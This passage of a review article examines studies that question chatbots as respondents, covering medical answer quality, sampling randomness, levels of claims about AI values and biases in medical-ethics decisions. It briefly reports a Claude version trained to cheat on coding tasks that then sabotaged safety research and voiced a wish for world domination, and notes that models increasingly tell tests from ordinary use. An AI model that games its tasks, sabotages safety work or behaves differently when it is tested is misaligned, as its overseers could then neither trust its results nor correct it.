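# Studies that treat chatbots as respondents, and what they lead people to believe about AI values

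## What a chatbot-as-respondent study is

A chatbot-as-respondent study is research whose main data are a chatbot's answers to questions the researchers chose. A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that replies in ordinary language to whatever a user types. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. The researchers ask their questions, save the replies, score or interpret them, and publish the result as a finding about the chatbot. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, physicians have done this with patients' questions, lawyers with statutes and disputes, and humanities scholars with long conversations about meaning and morality.

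The method follows the format of surveys and exams, which researchers designed for people. It is quick and cheap, and it needs no patients or volunteers. But it is hard to know what a reply shows about the system that produced it. Some researchers report only the text of the answers. Others conclude that a chatbot is empathetic, holds certain moral values, or is "aligned", meaning that it behaves as somebody wants it to.

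### An ordinary example

In September 2026, Shi, Zhou and colleagues at the Children's Hospital of Soochow University in China published a typical study of this kind, *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*. They compared five chatbots' answers to 44 questions that parents might ask about vitamin D deficiency.

The team gathered 92 candidate questions from search trends, parents' forums, patient leaflets, clinical guidelines and discussions among experts, then cut the list to 44 and reworded it in plain English. No parent wrote the questions or checked the wording. The selection leans towards routine matters, with nine questions on symptoms, eight on prevention and dosage, and one each on overdose and emergency care.

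Between 10 and 15 May 2026, the researchers entered each question once into ChatGPT, Gemini and three Chinese services, Qianwen, DeepSeek and Doubao. They opened a new chat every time and left the settings unchanged. Before each question, they typed the same instruction, which asked for plain language and a clear statement of when a child needs medical evaluation or urgent care. Raters later marked an answer as unsafe if it left out urgent-care advice in an emergency, which the instruction had reminded the chatbot to include. Parents who type only the question don't give that reminder, so the answers they get at home may be less safe than those in the study.

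The team saved the text of all 220 answers but no screenshots or platform logs. They did not record the exact times, the subscription tiers or whether the chatbots' memory features were on, and they could not determine which variant of DeepSeek had answered. Doubao's most recent update came on the last day of data collection.

Five healthcare professionals rated the answers after the team shuffled them and removed the chatbots' names. They decided by majority whether each answer was safe, and scored accuracy and empathy from 1 to 5. To score accuracy, they used reference answers that the team had based on clinical guidelines. They also applied four standard scales for written health information. The raters' close agreement shows that they judged the same text consistently, but a chatbot might still produce different text if asked again.

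They judged 20 of the 220 answers (9.1%) unsafe, ranging from two of 44 for ChatGPT to six of 44 for Doubao. With so few unsafe answers, the difference could easily be chance, but Shi and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the five are equally safe. ChatGPT had the highest median accuracy. DeepSeek and Doubao scored highest for empathy, but the gap between chatbots was small (an effect size of 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1). All five scored poorly on a 1997 checklist that rewards web pages for naming their authors, sources and dates, though this may be more because of the checklist than the chatbots.

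The authors followed the CHART reporting guideline for such studies. They call their findings exploratory and describe them as a "single-run, time-specific snapshot". They make no claim about values, but the word "empathy" can easily lead a reader to think that DeepSeek is an empathetic chatbot, when the raters scored how empathetic a text sounded, on a single item.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

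A single run limits the conclusions because a chatbot's answer depends partly on chance. Developers first train a model on an enormous collection of documents to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. When someone types a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer ends. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) compare this to rolling a die on which likelier words occupy more sides. An answer of a few hundred words takes a few hundred rolls, and each roll changes the odds for those that follow.

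After this first phase, a model will continue any document, including one full of insults or errors. *The persona selection model*, a post from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, explains how a text predictor becomes an assistant. The developer lays out the conversation as a script between a user and a character called the Assistant, and the model fills in the Assistant's part. Further training, called post-training, then makes helpful and knowledgeable replies more likely and harmful ones less likely, often using people's ratings. The full version of the argument, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), describes the Assistant as something like a character in a story that the model generates. Anthropic leaves open how complete this account is. If it is even roughly right, a sentence such as "I care about your child's health" reflects how the developer has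 shaped a character, and researchers cannot treat it as the underlying system's report about itself.

A chatbot can also be given instructions before the user types anything. These instructions, called a system prompt, set a role, a tone or a list of forbidden subjects. Companies usually write one for their public chat services, where users do not see it, and researchers who connect to a model through a programming interface can write their own. Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) used one in *'Simulacrum of Stories'* to tell the model to imagine itself as a particular person in an interview, give anecdotes and avoid bullet points.

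A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives "yes" an 80% chance and "no" a 20% chance. At temperature 0.5 the chances become 94% and 6%, and at temperature 2 they become 67% and 33%. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token.

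A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which in theory should produce the same answer every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one model gave 80 different answers when engineers sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there. The answers differed because computers round off long numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions, and that order changed with the number of other requests the server was handling. Once the engineers kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical.

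The model itself changes too. One product name can cover many releases, and a company may replace one with another without telling users. The choice of release can have a large effect on a finding. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025) describes a study in which researchers told GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer a personality test as an American or a South Korean adult. Only GPT-4 reproduced the known differences between the two countries. Earlier messages in the same chat, a web search or a small change of wording can also alter an answer.

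### Studies that look similar

Some researchers put much the same questions to the same chatbots to learn about people. The chatbot stands in for a human research subject and is called a synthetic participant. Schröder and colleagues describe the usual prompt as a description of the person to imitate, a scenario, and the questionnaire. Supporters hope to save time and money and to spare vulnerable people from distressing research. In an early review, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University and his co-authors found 13 papers and three commercial products that replaced human participants in this way or proposed to. Scientific American covered the review in *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants*.

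The two kinds of study draw conclusions about different things, so their conclusions need different checks. A claim about people needs to be compared with human answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), a paper on chatbots as human stand-ins, applies this rule in its literature search by leaving out a study of how language models play strategic games, because that study never compared the models' choices with people's.

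Chatbots' ratings can match people's closely on familiar material and poorly elsewhere. Schröder and colleagues took 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and changed a few letters or words in each to change its meaning. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame ..." became "to shave him". 374 Americans rated either the old or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original items, but only at 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones. People rated the original beard scenario −2.94 and the altered one +0.48, while GPT-4o-mini rated them −3.90 and −3.82. The set is small, some of the new scenarios are odd, and developers have since replaced the models, so the gap may be a different size today. The study still shows that a close match on well-known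 items is weak evidence of a match on new ones.

Larger comparisons give mixed results. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a test on 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that some models recover the direction of an effect while others distort its size. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) reviews evidence indicating that simulated and human averages can match even when the spread of opinion does not. Hullman and colleagues accept simulated answers for exploring ideas, but for confirming a hypothesis they want researchers to collect some human answers as well and use them to correct the simulated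 ones statistically.

Kapania and colleagues had 19 qualitative researchers re-run interviews from their own projects with GPT-4 in the participant's role. The replies at first seemed surprisingly similar to the real transcripts, but after several turns the researchers found them detailed and shallow. They also objected that the people whose lives the model imitated had never consented. When one researcher described a low-income Latina student, the model told a story about what her community lacked, whereas it gave a student with no stated background supportive parents and an early start. Such replies are a poor guide to a chatbot's own values because the researcher has told it to be someone else.

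Trials in which people use a chatbot are easier to tell apart from chatbot-as-respondent studies. Researchers observe patients, students or lawyers and measure what they understand, decide or do. The vitamin D study had no participants, and it used readability formulas based on syllable counts and sentence lengths, which don't measure whether a parent would understand the advice. Only a trial could show whether parents leave a vital symptom out of their question or ignore a correct answer.

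Developers also question their own models before release, to look for dangerous abilities and decide which safeguards to add. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These tests can look like chatbot-as-respondent studies, but the developer controls the version, system prompt and settings, and has to make a decision about release. The report warns that pre-release results do not reliably predict risk in real use, and that models now more often distinguish a test from ordinary use. Models can probably recognize academic studies as tests too, because a moral questionnaire looks so much like one.

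### Five levels of claim

Lin (2025) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that more ambitious claims need more evidence. If a model outputs "I am anxious", a researcher who only wants to sort texts by mood needs to show that the sorting is accurate, while a researcher who claims that the model has something like anxiety needs much more evidence. The same principle gives five levels of claims about values.

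In an invented example, a researcher asks version 4.1 of a chatbot, "My father is dying of cancer and my family wants to keep it from him. Should we?" The chatbot replies, "I would tell him. He has a right to the truth."

| Level of claim | What it amounts to in the invented case |
|---|---|
| 1. It wrote this once | On 3 March, version 4.1 advised this family to tell the father |
| 2. It usually writes this | Version 4.1 gives that advice in most replies to this question |
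| 3. It tends to act this way across situations | Version 4.1 favours telling patients the truth, including in tasks that never mention honesty |
| 4. It holds this value | Version 4.1 values honesty |
| 5. It is or is not aligned | Version 4.1 behaves, or fails to behave, as some named party wants |

To show that a chatbot gave a particular answer once, a study needs a record of the full prompt, the whole answer, the date, the model version and the settings. The vitamin D study falls slightly short of this because nobody can tell which DeepSeek model wrote the DeepSeek answers.

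To say that the chatbot usually gives this answer, the researcher has to repeat the question many times, in fresh chats and reworded without changing its meaning. Suppose version 4.1 advises secrecy in one reply out of ten. A single query will miss this 90% of the time, and ten queries will miss it 35% of the time. It takes about 30 queries to bring the risk of missing it below 5%. Lin cautions that answers generated at temperature 0 look very consistent but may not resemble what ordinary users see. Lin also warns that 1,000 replies from one model are not 1,000 independent participants, so statistics that treat them that way will look far too precise.

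To measure a tendency across situations, a researcher needs to give the model different tasks, not just repeat the original question. The researcher could have version 4.1 turn a scan report into a letter for the patient, or manage a clinic's messages after a relative has asked the staff to keep quiet. In some tasks, being candid should have a downside, and some should never use the word "honesty". The moral scenarios above show why the tasks need to vary, since the models' ratings matched people's only until the scenarios changed. Lin also cites a model that scored low on extraversion in a questionnaire and then wrote highly extraverted replies to open-ended scenarios.

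Saying that the chatbot holds a value raises the problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists disagree about what this requires. Lin sets out a causal account, in which the attribute must exist in the system and changes in it must cause changes in the score. Researchers would then have to find something inside version 4.1 that produces its frankness and show that changing it changes the answers. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes less demanding accounts. One requires that scores relate to other measurements as theory predicts, and another requires that the evidence support the particular interpretation and use of a score.

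On any of these accounts, the researcher has to rule out more mundane explanations. Version 4.1's answer may match what the user seemed to want to hear, repeat a stock phrase from medical ethics, or reflect a character that another system prompt would replace. What remains to be proved then depends on what "holding a value" means. Good evidence of a tendency across situations will nearly satisfy someone who means a steady disposition, but no number of answers will convince someone who means that the chatbot cares about honesty. Authors who use the phrase should say which they mean.

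Anyone who makes a claim about a chatbot's alignment needs to say whom it is meant to be aligned with and what that party wants, and needs evidence from the whole range of situations involved, including rare and dangerous ones. Honesty about a diagnosis is a small part of that range, since version 4.1 could be candid with patients and still help a fraudster. Alignment in this sense concerns behaviour, so the claim doesn't require showing that the chatbot holds any value. A single answer can disprove such a claim but can't establish it. If a developer has promised that its chatbot will never recommend a lethal dose, one well-documented recommendation of such a dose disproves the promise.

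### Whose wishes "alignment" refers to

Authors use "alignment" for at least three different matches, and a result about one of them says little about the others.

Shi and colleagues measured agreement with experts, without using the word "align", when their raters compared answers with clinical guidelines. In research on synthetic participants, to "align" usually means to give the answers that people give. Schröder and colleagues use the word this way, and so do Hullman and colleagues when they write of "observed alignment between LLM and human results". The standard is typically a population's average answer, including its faults. Schröder and colleagues point out that a good simulation of human psychology might even need to reproduce human biases.

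Developers use "misaligned" in another sense, to describe a model that doesn't behave as they intended. Anthropic applies the word to a version of Claude that researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks, because it then also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. A chatbot could be misaligned in this sense and still score well on a medical quiz or an opinion survey.

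The three can differ widely, as in the case of the dying father. Suppose a panel of palliative-care physicians favours telling him, most people in his country would leave the decision to the family, and the developer wanted its chatbot to set out the considerations without giving a verdict. The answer "I would tell him" then matches the physicians' view but not the public's view or what the developer wanted.

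## How the number of studies grew

Few studies like the vitamin D study existed before 2023. In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. They reported roughly 3.2 papers a day, although dividing their total by the number of days gives about 3.4. Other researchers got very different totals, because the count depends on which database they search, which search terms they use and which kinds of paper they include. Many counts also include papers about chatbots whose authors never questioned one.

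### The first months

For *A SWOT (Strengths, Weaknesses, Opportunities, and Threats) Analysis of ChatGPT* (2023), Gödde, Nöhl and colleagues searched PubMed, a public index of biomedical papers, for records containing the word "ChatGPT". They found 6 papers from December 2022, 16 from January 2023, 68 from February and 88 from March. *What is important, what is reality, what is hallucination?* reports that the same word returned 138 results on 17 March and 674 on 26 June, so the total was doubling about every six weeks. Only COVID-19 papers had shown a similar rise on PubMed. Gödde and colleagues compared the two topics week by week and found roughly equal numbers of papers for the first month, then far more on COVID-19.

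Most of the early papers were letters, editorials, essays or commentaries. Of the 160 that Gödde and colleagues examined, 77 were editorials or letters, 43 were essays or commentaries, and only 21 were studies. *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Rise of ChatGPT in Medical Research* (Barrington, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) covered 267 peer-reviewed papers from the first half of 2023, drawn from four databases. Of these, 91 were letters, 81 were editorials or commentaries, and 78 were articles, including surveys and observational studies. The most common subject was the use of ChatGPT in research, with 62 papers, and 59 papers evaluated the chatbot's abilities or accuracy. A count of "ChatGPT papers" from early 2023 therefore mostly measures how much physicians were writing about the chatbot, and is a weaker measure of how often they were asking it questions.

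The 267 papers appeared in 177 journals. *Annals of Biomedical Engineering* published the most (14), followed by *Aesthetic Surgery Journal* (13) and *Cureus* (10), an open-access general medical journal. By January 2024 *Cureus* had a clear lead. *Global trends and hotspots of ChatGPT in medical research* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) found 1,239 papers from the previous 13 months in Web of Science, a database that covers all fields, and 127 of them were in *Cureus*. The mix of publication types had also changed, with Web of Science labelling 760 of the papers as articles, 196 as letters and 144 as editorial material.

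### Growth from year to year

Two later counts cover several years each. In *Mapping the generative era*, Peng, Tuo and colleagues (2026) searched twelve biomedical categories of Web of Science for ChatGPT and broader terms such as "large language model", and kept only articles and reviews. In *ChatGPT-related research in medical education*, Liu and Huang (2026) used the same database for a narrower subject.

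| Papers in Web of Science | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models in twelve biomedical categories (Peng and colleagues) | 4 | 198 | 696 | 1,327 | not covered |
| ChatGPT in medical education (Liu and Huang) | not covered | 66 | 169 | 242 | 188 by 5 September |

The figure of 198 for 2023 is far below the 1,239 that Liu and colleagues found in the same database for a period only one month longer. Part of the gap arises because Peng and colleagues left out letters and editorials. But Liu and colleagues' total included 760 articles, so most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of categories. The twelve do not include ophthalmology, psychiatry or medical informatics. Counts also depend on the database. Liu and Huang found 665 papers on medical education in Web of Science and 1,106 in PubMed, or 532 and 898 under a stricter definition of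 the subject. A graph that combines figures from different counts will therefore show jumps that do not reflect changes in research activity.

The number of papers in each count is still rising, but growth has slowed. The total in the twelve categories grew 3.5-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. Medical education had 188 papers by early September 2026, which would become about 275 for the full year at the same pace, compared with 242 in 2025. *A bibliometric analysis of large language models in mental health research* also reports slower growth after 2024. Its count rose from 8 papers in 2020 to 167 in 2025.

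All these figures are for medicine. Gande, Gould and Ganti (2024), in *Bibliometric analysis of ChatGPT in medicine*, started with 1,440 ChatGPT papers from all fields between January and September 2023 and kept 786 as medical. The other 654 include papers on all other subjects and papers from indexes that the team left out, so we can't use them to count papers in law or the humanities. The medical growth rates can't be applied to those fields either, because they have their own journals and publishing habits.

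### What the 4,609 studies contain

Chen and colleagues sorted their studies by how close each came to the care of real patients.

| Type of study | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |

The first two types, which together make up 77% of the total, come closest to studies that treat chatbots as respondents. Some studies with real patient data may follow the same format, for example if a team gives a model old case notes and asks for a diagnosis. Only 19 of the 4,609 studies were prospective randomised trials, in which researchers randomly assign who gets the tool and then follow what happens.

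An earlier systematic review of 519 healthcare evaluations, which searched for studies up to February 2024, found that only 5% used real patient data. The rise to 23% could mean that research has moved closer to clinical practice, but the two reviews may also have defined real patient data differently. In the earlier review, about 95% of studies measured accuracy, while 16% looked at fairness, bias or toxicity. None of these counts shows how many papers draw conclusions about a chatbot's values, so the thousands of studies in the totals are not necessarily about values.

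Many of the studies are small. Chen and colleagues found that at least a quarter had a sample of fewer than 30. A chatbot that answers 24 of 30 questions correctly scores 80%, but its accuracy on questions of that kind could plausibly be from about 60% to about 90%. The models did better than people in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons, and the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and on the level of training.

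OpenAI's models made up 65.7% of those evaluated, and Google's Gemini and its predecessor, Bard, made up another 13.1%. Published medical research on chatbots is therefore largely about one company's products. The counts based on searches for only "ChatGPT" are skewed even further toward OpenAI, because they miss papers that name only a competitor.

### Errors from screening with a language model

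Chen and colleagues used a language model to help with the review because there were too many papers to sort by hand. In such screening, the model typically receives a paper's title and abstract and the reviewers' criteria, then labels the paper for inclusion or exclusion. It can then sort the remaining papers into categories. The wording of the instruction affects the result. For example, a model told to keep anything doubtful will miss fewer relevant papers but include more irrelevant ones.

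The review's abstract gives no error rate for this step, but an invented example shows how much errors could matter. Suppose a search returns 50,000 records, of which 4,600 are relevant. If a model misses 5% of the relevant papers and wrongly keeps 1% of the others, it leaves out 230 relevant papers and includes 454 irrelevant ones. The total would be 224 too high, or about 5%, and nearly one in ten of the papers counted would be irrelevant.

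Sorting errors matter most for the rarest category. If the model had missed a quarter of the randomised trials, the true number would be about 25 instead of 19, and trials would still be very rare. The opposite error would be more serious, since mislabelling 1% of the remaining studies as trials would add 46 false ones. The finding that trials are scarce can therefore hold despite a fair amount of error. The split between simulated scenarios and real patient data is less certain, because an abstract may not make clear whether a case came from hospital records or was invented by a physician. A model that misclassifies such abstracts is likely to make the same mistake each time, so the errors would not cancel out over thousands of papers.

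In the earlier review of 519 evaluations, GPT-4 and at least one human reviewer categorised every study, and people made the final decisions. Human review helps prevent some of these errors but takes far longer.

### Explanations for the boom

These counts show what researchers published and where, but not why they chose the method, so the evidence for any explanation is indirect.

Low cost is a plausible reason for the growth. Shi and colleagues collected all 220 answers for the vitamin D study within six days, and many of the studies in the large review had small samples. Funding records also suggest that the studies cost little. The US National Institutes of Health, the most frequent funder in the count by Liu and colleagues, supported only 31 of the 1,239 papers. But the count includes letters and editorials, which seldom need a grant, and it has no figure for other medical research to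 compare with. The idea that low cost attracted researchers is still a conjecture.

A related explanation is that most exam-style and simulated studies don't require researchers to recruit patients. Many teams still need clinicians to write reference answers or rate the chatbots' replies. Two editors of *JAMA Network Open*, Roy Perlis and Stephan Fihn, told authors in October 2023 that these experts may themselves count as research participants, and that an ethics board should decide. Massachusetts General Hospital summarises their guidance in *JAMA Network Open Publishes Criteria for Manuscripts Reporting Clinical Use of AI*.

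There is better evidence that authors repeat one design with a new specialty or a new model. By mid-2023, Barrington and colleagues had already found papers for 20 non-surgical and 12 surgical specialties. In obstetrics and gynaecology, an early count from May 2023 found no relevant papers over 69 days, but Gande and colleagues found 28 by September. New models spread similarly, and Liu and Huang list DeepSeek among terms that have recently become common in medical education. *JAMA Network Open*, which was receiving dozens of manuscripts on language models every month, announced that it would not publish comparisons between versions of a model. The rule suggests that authors had been submitting such comparisons.

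Repetition can be useful, since a chatbot that does well on radiology questions may do badly on obstetric ones. But a design that takes little effort to repeat may produce more papers than reviewers can check properly. *More science friction for less science fiction* raises this problem for a different kind of research, in which authors produce similar papers from shared datasets, so it offers a useful parallel but no evidence about chatbot studies. It proposes that journals warn one another about sudden spikes in repetitive submissions.

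Fast publication probably helped the number of studies grow at the start. Gödde and colleagues found an average of 16 days to publication, although only 53 of their 160 papers gave the necessary dates and most of the 160 were short opinion pieces. Gande and colleagues attribute *Cureus*'s lead to its quick peer review and an early call for papers on ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues excluded letters and still found nearly seven times as many papers in 2025 as in 2023, so letters cannot explain the later growth.

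Chatbots may also have made the papers quicker to write. In the first four months, authors used ChatGPT for at least part of the text in 19 of the 160 papers that Gödde and colleagues examined. Morley, Kost and colleagues (2025), who edit a family medicine journal, warn that people can now have AI criticise one new paper after another and turn the results into letters. This could inflate counts that include letters, whatever the letters are about.

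When they were only a few months old, the 267 papers from early 2023 had an average of 7.5 citations each, but the median was one. The 20 most cited papers received about 61% of all the citations, and a test of ChatGPT on the US medical licensing exam had the most, with 147. Opinion pieces could do just as well. In *The scholarly footprint of ChatGPT*, the two most cited items in the sample were an editorial and a short note, both about listing ChatGPT as an author. A few question-and-answer studies have since become very well known. A 2023 comparison by Ayers and colleagues of physicians' and ChatGPT's replies to patients had 1,466 citations in the count by Peng and colleagues. Authors of other studies may have hoped for similar success.

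For a young physician, having another publication may matter more than how often others cite it. Barrington and colleagues point out that applicants for US training posts in plastic surgery and neurosurgery have the longest publication lists, and suggest that ChatGPT could accelerate this competition to publish. If the competition had driven the early boom, both specialties should have produced many papers. Plastic surgery produced 18, the most of any surgical field, but neurosurgery produced only four.

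## What medical studies claim about chatbot values

Medical researchers first studied whether chatbots' answers were correct, and some now study what chatbots value. Studies of correctness continue, even on moral questions. Zelenski's *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios* (2026) treats medical ethics as a matter of proficiency, and *Putting AI to the Test*, from the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine, describes research into how effectively five chatbots handle real ethics cases.

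Most of these studies rely on four principles that medical schools teach: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding foreseeable harm) and justice (treating people fairly). The principles are deliberately unranked, so two competent physicians can weigh them differently without either being wrong. This makes it difficult to write an answer key for the studies that need one.

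### Value judgements inside an accuracy score

Ratings of accuracy, safety and empathy depend on the values of the people who write the reference answers, decide which harms count as "unsafe", and score the responses. The vitamin D team counted missing urgent-care advice as unsafe, but a physician who worries about overcrowded emergency departments might also want to penalise needless alarm. Five professionals scored empathy, but parents might have found the same sentences patronising.

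A Mayo Clinic study, *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, 2025), shows how much results depend on the choice of standard. The team wrote 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy and used the majority view of five physicians, from emergency medicine, surgery and radiology, as the standard. ChatGPT matched it in 27 cases and Gemini in 22. The researchers then revised their prompts until agreement stopped improving, which raised the totals to 39 and 38.

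In one case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs surgery, though not urgently. Gemini first said the surgeon could proceed because the operation was in her interest. It answered no when the revised question asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", wording that largely reveals the answer. The team measured the improvement on the same 44 cases, so nobody knows how well the revised prompts would work on new ones. Their conclusion that models "can be better aligned to human responses" holds for the majority view of these five physicians, and a panel of patients might have set a different target.

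Some authors base claims about a model's morality on a test score. *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark* reports that all but one of the models it tested consistently beat random guessing on triage questions, which ask who should get treatment first. The authors conclude that models have "a good understanding of moral values". But a student could also beat random guessing by memorising a triage protocol, even if they thought it was unjust.

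### A values questionnaire and four dilemmas

Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024), in *Embedded values-like shape ethical reasoning of large language models*, asked about values directly, using a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It contains 57 short descriptions of people, and respondents rate how similar they are to each person from 1 to 6. In November 2023, the team gave the questionnaire to Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 20 times each, and compared their average scores with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups.

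All four models scored above the human median on universalism, which covers equality and concern for everyone's welfare. Bard, Claude 2 and GPT-4 also scored higher than people on self-direction and lower on power and tradition. GPT-3.5 showed the reverse on all three. The authors saw a possible Western bias in the overall pattern.

They then presented four dilemmas from primary care, ten times per model, and asked for one of two options. Two dilemmas, about flu vaccines and an experimental therapy abroad, set universalism against power. The models chose the universalist option in 30 of 40 answers to the first and 38 of 40 to the second. The other two, about dialysis at the end of life and contraception, set self-direction against tradition, and all 80 answers favoured self-direction. (The methods section gives a total of 80 answers for all four dilemmas, but the results add up to 160.)

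Hadar-Shoval and colleagues say they don't attribute human values to the models, only "value-like constructs". Yet they conclude that these constructs "shape ethical decision-making", which is a causal claim. Testing it would require changing a model's profile and seeing whether its choices change. They only compared four profiles with four sets of choices. GPT-3.5 fits the claim badly, because it scored above people on tradition and below them on self-direction, then chose self-direction every time. The claim could still be true, since a model can score tradition higher than most people do and still rank it below self-direction. But a model that had only learned textbook medical ethics would have given the same 80 answers.

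The questionnaire may also work differently on models. In Schwartz's theory, neighbouring values such as conformity and tradition are compatible, so they should tend to rise and fall together. Across the models' answers, the correlation between those two was only 0.05. The authors report this and still judge the questionnaire valid. Their data are good evidence for a second-level claim, that these four versions usually gave these answers in late 2023. The statement that embedded values shape decisions is a fourth-level claim.

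### Agreement among models and among physicians

Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues measured agreement instead of scoring a value in their 2024 preprint, *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*. They had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 each write 416 multiple-choice questions based on an American ethics manual for physicians. Each model then answered all 1,248 questions, and 12 physicians each answered a random tenth of them.

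| Who was compared | Rate of agreement |
|---|---|
| Models with other models | 76.8% |
| Physicians with models | 57.9% |
| Physicians with other physicians | 55.9% |

The authors infer that the models adhere more consistently to established principles and could be useful as consultants in ambiguous cases. The figures don't support this, because the same pattern can arise without any ethical skill. Suppose a question has two options and 60% of physicians favour the first. Two random physicians will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always picks the first option will agree with a random physician 60% of the time, and two such models will always agree with each other, as would two models that always picked the minority option.

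The models also wrote the questions, so the questions may favour issues and phrasings on which the models agree. The physicians came from different countries and specialties, so some of their disagreements may reflect local law or custom. Soffer and colleagues raise the possibility that several conflicting answers are equally right, in which case a consultant who always gives the same answer has not resolved the disagreement.

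Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (October 2026) found a similar rate of agreement but drew a much more modest conclusion in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*. They gave five models 60 yes-or-no dilemmas, three times each at temperature 0. The models agreed in 79.0% of comparisons, but a good deal of that agreement would occur by chance because most answers were "no". Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.55, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement.

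Four of the models said "yes", endorsing the proposed action, in 38.9% to 44.4% of their answers. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller and older model, did so in 16.7%. Depending on the model, answers were the same in all three runs in 85% to 100% of cases. In two of seven sampled cases where all five models said no, their main justifications differed materially.

Mitsuyama and colleagues set no correct answers and state that their results "do not establish ethical correctness". They describe what particular chatbot versions recommended, and their evidence is suited to that. The evidence is still limited, because the typical scenario is 18 words long and no trained ethicist helped write or review the cases.

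### Altered puzzles and changed patients

Changing a well-known case can help show whether a model weighs the values in it or repeats a familiar answer. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, and their colleagues tested several commercially available models this way, using riddles and medical dilemmas.

In one riddle, a surgeon refuses to operate on an injured boy because he is her son. The riddle works because many people assume that a surgeon is a man. The researchers changed it to say explicitly that the surgeon was the boy's father, and some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother. They also changed a well-known dilemma in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. In the new version the parents had already agreed to the transfusion, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal.

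A researcher who tested only the original transfusion case might have concluded that the models put a child's life above the parents' religious wishes. The altered case suggests that some of them had merely recognised a famous dilemma. *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning* (Soffer, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) suggests only that patterns in the training data may contribute to such errors. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes a similar rigidity in ordinary clinical problems, so the cause may have little to do with values.

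Other Mount Sinai studies keep the case the same and change who the patient is. In *Socio-Demographic Modifiers Shape Large Language Models' Ethical Decisions*, Sorin, Korfiatis and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 scenarios that each set two ethical principles against each other. They gave nine open-source models each scenario without a social description and with each of 53 descriptions, ten times per combination, for a total of nearly half a million prompts. Every model changed some of its choices. The models more often chose the utilitarian option, which aims at the greatest overall benefit, when the patient had a high income, and more often chose autonomy when the patient belonged to a marginalised group.

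An earlier version of the paper was titled *Socio-Demographic Bias in Large Language Models Alters Ethical Decision-Making in Healthcare*. Replacing "bias" with "modifiers" was sensible, because a change in a model's choice isn't always unfair. A patient's income may matter ethically if the dilemma concerns an expensive treatment. The results show that social details change the models' ethical choices, but they don't show which choices were right.

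Bias is easier to establish for recommendations that should depend on clinical facts. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes a study in which nine models assessed 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds and the same clinical information, producing 1.7 million outputs. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes the results: models recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients, and urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified the differences.

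A study can collect many outputs from a narrow set of conditions. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) collected 30,618 forced choices between patients with equal clinical need, but all came from seven scenarios and one model on one day. Effect sizes can also vary by task. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, which used dental X-rays, adding demographic details changed the treatment plan in 2.0% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 9.0% for GPT-5.4. Such figures need to be compared with how often a model changes its answer to an identical prompt.

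### Inferring priorities from decisions

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, designed a test for cases with no single right answer. They wanted to infer priorities from decisions because both models and physicians sometimes make choices that don't match their stated values.

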